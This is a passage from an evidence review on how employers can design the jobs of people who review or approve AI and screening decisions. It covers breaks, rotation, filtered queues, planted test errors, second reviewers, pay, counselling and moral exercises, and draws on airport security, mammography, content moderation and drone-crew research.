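Blurring images and offering resilience courses don't change the job itself. An employer can also change how long people review without a break, how many decisions they make, what they learn afterwards and whether they can refuse. Nearly all the evidence on such changes comes from comparable jobs, mainly airport security and breast cancer screening. Few studies measured both how people felt and what they missed.

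### Breaks and shorter spells

EU rules let airport security screeners inspect X-ray images of bags for only 20 minutes at a time. They then take a ten-minute break or switch to another task, which should let their attention recover. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) write that the limit seems to come from general research on vigilance, not from studies of baggage screening. In a four-month test at an international airport, they randomly assigned screeners either to keep to 20 minutes or to work for up to an hour, with permission to stop when they felt tired. The second group's sessions averaged about 35 minutes.

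Software added images of weapons to some bags, so the researchers could count how many each person found. In the group with longer sessions, detection stayed steady when bags came at a low or average rate and fell over time only when they came quickly. (One coefficient in the paper has a sign that implies the opposite, but this is probably a misprint, since the abstract and discussion both support the result given here.) Buser and colleagues also describe an earlier airport study of screeners who saw more than 5.4 images a minute. These screeners detected 94% of planted threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, so their miss rate more than doubled.

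Breaks may therefore do little for detection if the employer speeds up the queue to make up for them. With 20 minutes on and ten minutes off, breaks take up a third of the shift. People would have to work 50% faster between breaks to get through the same number of cases, and long spells were risky because of the fast pace.

Experts who set their own pace may not need fixed limits on how much they do between breaks. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) studied 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The experts' cancer detection rate did not fall significantly over as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. They became more reluctant to recall women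 (a higher criterion), but their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue did not clearly change.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that experts should choose the length of their own sessions. That seems reasonable for these experts, but the results don't rule out a decline in detection. By the 200th case, the confidence interval for the odds of detecting a cancer runs from about a fifth lower to slightly higher. The experts could also stop when they felt themselves getting worse, which an overseer with a quota often can't do.

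The benefit of breaks to wellbeing is clearer. In *Take a break* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2023), 45 breast screeners read 40 sets of three-dimensional X-ray images, which took about an hour and three-quarters. Average fatigue was 33% among the 21 who had a break and 44% among the 24 who didn't. The full article, also called *Take a break*, reports no significant effect on accuracy. Buser and colleagues describe a simulation in which screeners who worked for an hour without a break reported more distress than those who rested for ten minutes after every 20 minutes of work. In another simulation, novices did equally well with five-minute breaks, ten-minute breaks and breaks they chose themselves, so employers can probably let people decide when to rest.

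A quiet room also helps a little. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 planted images that 1,482 screeners had inspected, sometimes at a noisy checkpoint and sometimes in a separate room. A screener who finds 88% of planted threats at the checkpoint would find an estimated 89% or so in the separate room, a much smaller difference than those between individual screeners.

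### Rotation

Rotation moves people between tasks so that nobody does the worst one all day. In its advice on online content reviewers, EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, recommends that employers alternate disturbing material with neutral material, cap the hours anyone spends on the worst material, and let people move temporarily to an easier queue. The advice includes no measurements of how well this works. Airport screeners already rotate between the X-ray screen and tasks such as searching passengers, but Latscha and colleagues did not compare screeners who rotate with those who don't.

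Rotation also exposes more people. Suppose a company has six hours of violent video to review each day. Two moderators could watch three hours each, or six could watch one hour each. If harm grows in proportion to hours, rotation only spreads the same total harm across more people. If people can cope with one hour but not with three, rotation prevents harm. If a single video can cause lasting intrusive memories, rotation may leave more people with such memories without reducing the total number of memories.

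Spence and DeMarco's survey hints that taking turns by the day may be better, because only the moderators who saw distressing content daily were clearly more distressed than the rest. If daily exposure caused that difference, giving all six moderators an hour a day would put them all in the worse-off group. Taking turns by the day would give each of them five working days between exposures, but six hours of violence on the sixth. Nobody has compared the two rotas.

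For overseers who see nothing disturbing, rotation mainly relieves boredom. It could improve detection for the same reason as a break, but rotation could also reduce detection if people rotate so widely that they never learn what a normal case looks like.

### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

An employer can also give people fewer decisions to approve. They then have more time for each case, and if the employer removes mostly safe cases, errors make up a larger share of the rest. The closest evidence is Anthropic's experiment, in which testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many requests and an automated check outperformed them. But Anthropic didn't test whether the same people catch more when they get fewer requests, and it didn't measure their wellbeing.

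Suppose six reviewers must approve 2,400 cases a day, or 400 each. A filter is then added that classes 90% of the cases as low-risk and approves them automatically, except for a random 5% of these low-risk cases, which still go to a reviewer. That leaves 108 sampled cases and the 240 others, or 58 cases per reviewer. At five minutes per case, each reviewer needs four hours and 50 minutes a day. Suppose also that the AI's decision is wrong in one in 1,000 low-risk cases and one in 20 of the others.

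| | Review everything | Filter and sample |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per reviewer | 400 | 58 |
| Time per case, with 4 hours 50 minutes of reviewing | About 44 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Wrong cases among all 2,400 | About 14 | About 14 |
| Wrong cases that no reviewer sees | 0 | About 2 |
| Share of reviewed cases that are wrong | 0.6% | 3.5% |

If reviewers catch 75% of the errors they see when they have five minutes per decision, the team with the filter catches about nine of the 14. Reviewing everything would catch more only if people could spot more than 64% of errors at 44 seconds per decision. Errors would also be six times rarer among the decisions they reviewed, which makes them easier to miss.

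The drawback of the filter is that two errors a day pass through it. Sampling hardly reduces that number, because reviewers come across a wrong low-risk case only about once every nine days. It is meant to show whether the filter is getting worse. If the error rate among low-risk cases rose to one in 100, reviewers would come across about one error a day, but about 20 a day would be getting through. The sampled cases should look like all the others in the queue, because people who know a case is "low-risk" will probably check it less carefully.

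This arrangement is acceptable only if errors in "low-risk" cases would do little harm as well as being unlikely. Two errors a day may be tolerable if they are mistyped addresses, but not if they are wrongful arrests.

The rota has some slack. Reviewers could rest for ten minutes after every ten cases and still finish in five hours and 40 minutes. If one person is ill, the others have about 70 cases each, or just under six hours of reviewing. If two are ill, the remaining four have 87 each, which takes seven and a quarter hours before any breaks, so the manager should let some cases wait.

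An employer could instead use the filter to cut staff. At 44 seconds per case, one person could review all 348 in about four and a quarter hours, and the other five would lose their jobs. There would be fewer approvals, but neither the reviewer nor the decisions would be safer.

The filter can also make the work harsher, because it removes most of the easy cases that gave people a rest. Spending five minutes on a violent video instead of 44 seconds helps the moderator make a better decision, but the longer exposure may harm them. People who oversee loan decisions or code don't face this conflict, though a day of only difficult cases can still exhaust them.

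### Judging before seeing the AI's recommendation

People who must commit to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion can't simply adopt it. Wrong suggestions badly misled inexperienced mammogram readers but seldom changed the minds of the West Point cadets, who had answered first. However, the two groups were doing very different tasks, and neither study compared answering before seeing the suggestion with answering after.

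A less demanding version would ask reviewers to name the most suspicious part of a case before they decide. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe laboratory research on a similar idea. When people only had to pick the item that looked most like the target, they missed rare targets no more often than common ones. The higher miss rate for rare targets returned when they then had to decide whether that item was a target, which is a decision that an approval gate always requires.

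Judging a case before seeing the AI's verdict would probably help reviewers maintain their skills, much like the weekly plan that one radiation specialist made without AI. It also takes longer, because the reviewer does the whole job again. People who make their own choice may feel more responsible when something goes wrong, as participants in the delivery drone experiment did when they had more than one option. The method suits only some work. A caseworker can read a file and decide before seeing the AI's verdict, but someone who approves an agent's commands has nothing to judge until the agent proposes one. Using the method on a random tenth of cases, about six a day for each reviewer in the imaginary team, would limit the extra work and show how often people disagree with the AI when it hasn't influenced them.

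### Planted errors with feedback

Many airports use threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. It then shows the screener whether they found the threat. Screeners therefore see more threats and get feedback that they rarely get from real bags, and the software records their hit rate.

Becker and colleagues tested the principle with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary trials contained a T. About half of the students got 50 extra trials scattered among 250 ordinary ones. These extra trials always contained a T and gave feedback. The other students got 50 extra trials in a block, also with feedback, and half of these contained a T. Both methods helped students find more Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. The students seem to have become better at detecting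 Ts and not just readier to say "yes", although there were too few false alarms to calculate d′.

In a second experiment, people looked for both T and O. The benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted trials, and there was little sign of any benefit for a letter that never appeared in them. An employer who plants only invoices with wrong totals shouldn't expect reviewers to get better at spotting fraud. With feedback, people improved on both letters. Without it, they missed about 30% of the planted trials and still improved, but only on the letter they had seen often.

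Research at airports, cited by Becker and colleagues, offers some support from real work. Detection was higher at airports that had adopted the system than at those that hadn't, and screeners said it made the job more engaging. So planted errors might relieve boredom as well as improve detection, though the airports may have differed in other ways.

The fakes have to be convincing, or people will learn to recognise them as fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images. The screeners saw a visual flaw or an implausible scenario in 34% of the images, after the researchers corrected for how they had chosen them. The rate was 65% when the software placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it placed the threat in a bag.

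Planted errors can also feel like surveillance. At many European airports, screeners whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before they can inspect bags again. *Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2017), based on two years of fieldwork at an Italian airport, describes how the side effects of a change involving planted images can increase workers' resistance. *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on supporting moderators, cites moderators who found constant accuracy checks as stressful as a quota.

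Individual scores are also less informative than they look. Suppose each reviewer gets 40 planted errors a month, and the employer retrains anyone who catches fewer than 70%. A reviewer whose long-run catch rate is 75% would still fail in about 18% of months by bad luck alone, or roughly twice a year. The monthly average for all six reviewers would be accurate to within about five or six percentage points. Employers would therefore do better to use the scores to check the queue and the workload, and to discuss missed cases with reviewers without punishing them. That might also make reviewers feel less watched.

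Every video of abuse planted in a content moderator's queue is one more that somebody has to watch, so planting errors suits harmless material much better.

### A second reviewer

The AI Act has a two-person rule for facial recognition. If each checker catches 75% of wrong matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch about 94%. But they probably find the same matches difficult, so the real figure would be lower. If either checker can reject a match, and each needlessly rejects 2% of correct ones, needless rejections also nearly double, to about 4%.

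Laboratory evidence on whether a second person helps is mixed. Becker and colleagues report that having two people search reduced the extra misses that occur when targets are rare in one study but not in another. Breast screening in England uses two experts for every woman, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied how accuracy changes over a session, not how much the second expert adds. A second reviewer who can see that a colleague has already approved a case may trust the colleague instead of checking, just as people do with a machine.

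Nobody seems to have measured how a second review affects wellbeing. Sharing a grave decision might make guilt easier to bear, and it gives each reviewer someone who knows the case, but it also exposes two people to every disturbing image. If two people reviewed every case, each member of the imaginary team would have 116 cases and need almost ten hours a day. If each reviewer worked six hours, the team could give a second review to about 84 cases, roughly a third of the 240 that the filter didn't class as low-risk. It should choose those in which an error would do the most harm.

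### News of outcomes

Overseers often don't learn the outcomes of their decisions. Telling them could restore some of the work's meaning for people like the tutors, who still doubted their impact after their interface changed. It could also help reviewers correct their mistakes. Survey evidence on whether such feedback protects moderators is inconclusive.

The same news can deepen guilt. *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds*, which draws on interviews at American air bases, argues that looking again at the site of a strike can cause or worsen moral injury in drone crews. A welfare officer might be glad to learn that a proposal they rejected would have left a family without food, but news that a family went hungry because of one they approved could haunt them.

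The news that reaches overseers may also be one-sided. Someone who was wrongly arrested will probably complain, while a wrongly rejected match may go unnoticed. An overseer who hears only about bad approvals has a reason to reject more often (a lower criterion for rejection) without getting better at telling cases apart. Employers could send regular summaries that include errors caught and harm prevented, and let people choose whether to read about individual cases. An overseer who has to learn of a death should hear it from a colleague who can stay and talk, not from an automated message. These precautions seem sensible, but I know of no test of them.

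### Authority and time to refuse

Sterz and colleagues, cited by Faas and colleagues, argue that effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when they should, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. Someone who is exhausted may lack control over their actions, and someone with a punishing quota may give up on doing the job properly.

Steiger and colleagues connect this to a well-known model of stress at work, in which high demands do the most harm to people who have little control. Quotas and accuracy targets both raise demands and reduce control. Under this model, greater authority should protect wellbeing, but none of these sources tested this on overseers. Extra time alone may not improve detection. Becker and colleagues report that making people wait before they can respond does not eliminate the extra misses that occur when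 the things they are looking for are rare, and someone who has already decided to approve can wait without checking further.

Small rules can show whether reviewers have real authority. If rejecting a case requires a written justification and approving it takes one click, the employer is giving reviewers an incentive to approve, because it saves them time. A reviewer should be able to answer "I can't tell" and leave the case blocked until someone else looks at it. EU-OSHA similarly recommends letting content reviewers skip or reassign particularly disturbing items without a penalty.

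Each of these rules has a drawback. Skipped cases go to colleagues, who may end up with the worst cases. Blocking a case may delay someone's benefits or treatment. And people with real power to refuse have more reason to blame themselves when they don't use it. Giving them that power is still better than holding them responsible without it, which makes them a "moral crumple zone" that takes the blame for decisions they couldn't control.

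### Secure pay

Pay affects whether people can use these protections. EU-OSHA warns that workers may bypass safeguards to earn more or finish faster. Someone paid per item who takes an hour of breaks in an eight-hour day loses an eighth of the day's income, while an employee on a fixed salary loses nothing. EU-OSHA also notes that EU workplace safety law generally doesn't cover self-employed reviewers, so they have to arrange their own protection.

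UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, includes stable employment and living wages in its eight protocols for content moderation, alongside exposure limits and realistic quotas. The evidence on wellbeing comes mostly from interviews and surveys, including accounts from African moderators who struggled to pay rent. None of these studies tested whether raising people's pay affected how many errors they made.

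Bonuses for catching errors give people a reason to check, but they could conflict with secure pay. If the bonus is a large part of someone's income, a bad month can leave them unable to pay the rent, and they may start rejecting anything doubtful to avoid missing a planted error. A small bonus on top of a living wage would avoid most of this, but would also give them less reason to check.

### Chaplains and psychologists in the unit

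At Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, a Human Performance Team of chaplains, psychologists and other specialists supports drone crews. *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds* explains that ordinary counselling may not reach crew members because they fear losing their security clearance if they talk about a mission. The article therefore recommends that support staff be "read on", or given permission to know the details. It also advises chaplains to be regularly visible in the unit and not too theological, since many young service members don't identify with a religion.

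The article doesn't measure whether the team reduces distress. The earlier drop in distress after the Air Force placed psychologists in some units can't show that it does, because shifts and the survey also changed. Steiger and colleagues, two of whom worked for the moderation company TaskUs, cite a review in which workplace counselling reduced stress and psychological symptoms and improved work performance. That review covered workplaces in general, and better work performance doesn't necessarily mean catching more errors.

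Counsellors who work inside a unit understand the job better, but workers may see them as part of management. Some moderators believed their counsellors passed on what they heard. EU-OSHA recommends round-the-clock support that is confidential, separate from performance reviews and discipline, and available after the contract ends. It also recommends that employers monitor exposed workers with validated questionnaires, but this could make workers trust the support less if managers see individual answers. An outside health service could run the questionnaires and give the employer only group results.

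Support can also affect decisions. The team at Creech offers units a presentation on the psychology of killing, which covers just war theory and why a strike takes place. This may prepare people for reactions that would otherwise frighten them. But if a crew member is troubled because a strike was wrong, reassuring them would protect them but make the next decision worse. Support staff need a way to pass on concerns about the work without identifying who raised them.

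### Moral exercises

*Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) proposes exercises to train people's judgment. Each person writes down the risks of an AI system and recommends a way to reduce one of them. Participants then take turns reading their answers aloud, without comment, while the others take notes. In the full version, small groups then rank the recommendations. The method borrows from how early monastic communities made decisions and is meant to make people listen and take personal responsibility instead of following a checklist.

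The exercise had three pilots in 2024, with 13 employees of an Italian company, 20 participants at a research workshop and 15 students. The employees discussed an AI assistant that their company was testing. On a five-point scale, they rated the exercise 4.8 for usefulness and 4.2 for stimulating ethical reflection, and the company used their recommendations. The workshop participants, who discussed an imaginary tutoring system, tended to fall back on stock phrases such as "human in the loop", perhaps because people think harder about a system that affects them.

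These ratings show that people liked the exercise. The pilots didn't measure distress or whether anyone became better at catching errors, and the participants weren't overseers partway through a shift. Crafa and Scantamburlo acknowledge that the effect on people is hard to measure and that reading aloud may be awkward when a manager is in the circle. The exercise could also make moral injury more likely if it sharpens an overseer's conscience without giving them the power to refuse.

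### Ranking the arrangements

This ranking reflects how good the evidence is, not how large the benefit would be. "Analogy" means that the main evidence comes from other work or from laboratory tasks, and "argument" means that none of these studies tested the arrangement.

| Rank | Arrangement | Wellbeing | Detection | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted errors with feedback | More engaging for some, surveillance for others | Better in experiments, if the planted errors resemble real ones | Analogy |
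| 2 | Breaks and shorter spells | Less fatigue and distress in small studies | Little effect, except when the pace is high | Analogy |
| 3 | Fewer and better-chosen approvals | Not measured | Testers caught less after many requests | Partly direct |
| 4 | Embedded psychologists and chaplains | Counselling helps in other workplaces | Not measured | Analogy |
| 5 | Second reviewer | Not measured | Mixed results in experiments | Analogy |
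| 6 | News of outcomes | May add meaning or guilt | Feedback on planted errors helps | Analogy |
| 7 | Secure pay | Interviews and surveys link insecurity with distress | Not measured | Analogy |
| 8 | Rotation | A hint from how often moderators see distressing content | Not measured | Analogy |
| 9 | Authority and time to refuse | Predicted by a general model of stress | A forced delay alone doesn't solve the problem | Argument |
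| 10 | Judging before seeing the AI's recommendation | Not measured | Not compared with the usual order | Argument |
| 11 | Moral exercises | Participants liked them | Not measured | Argument |

An employer deciding what to do first would need a different order. Authority to refuse ranks low because hardly anyone has tested it, but without it the other arrangements can't protect the decision. A rested reviewer with a well-chosen queue and a good psychologist still can't stop a wrongful arrest if they have no power to refuse it.
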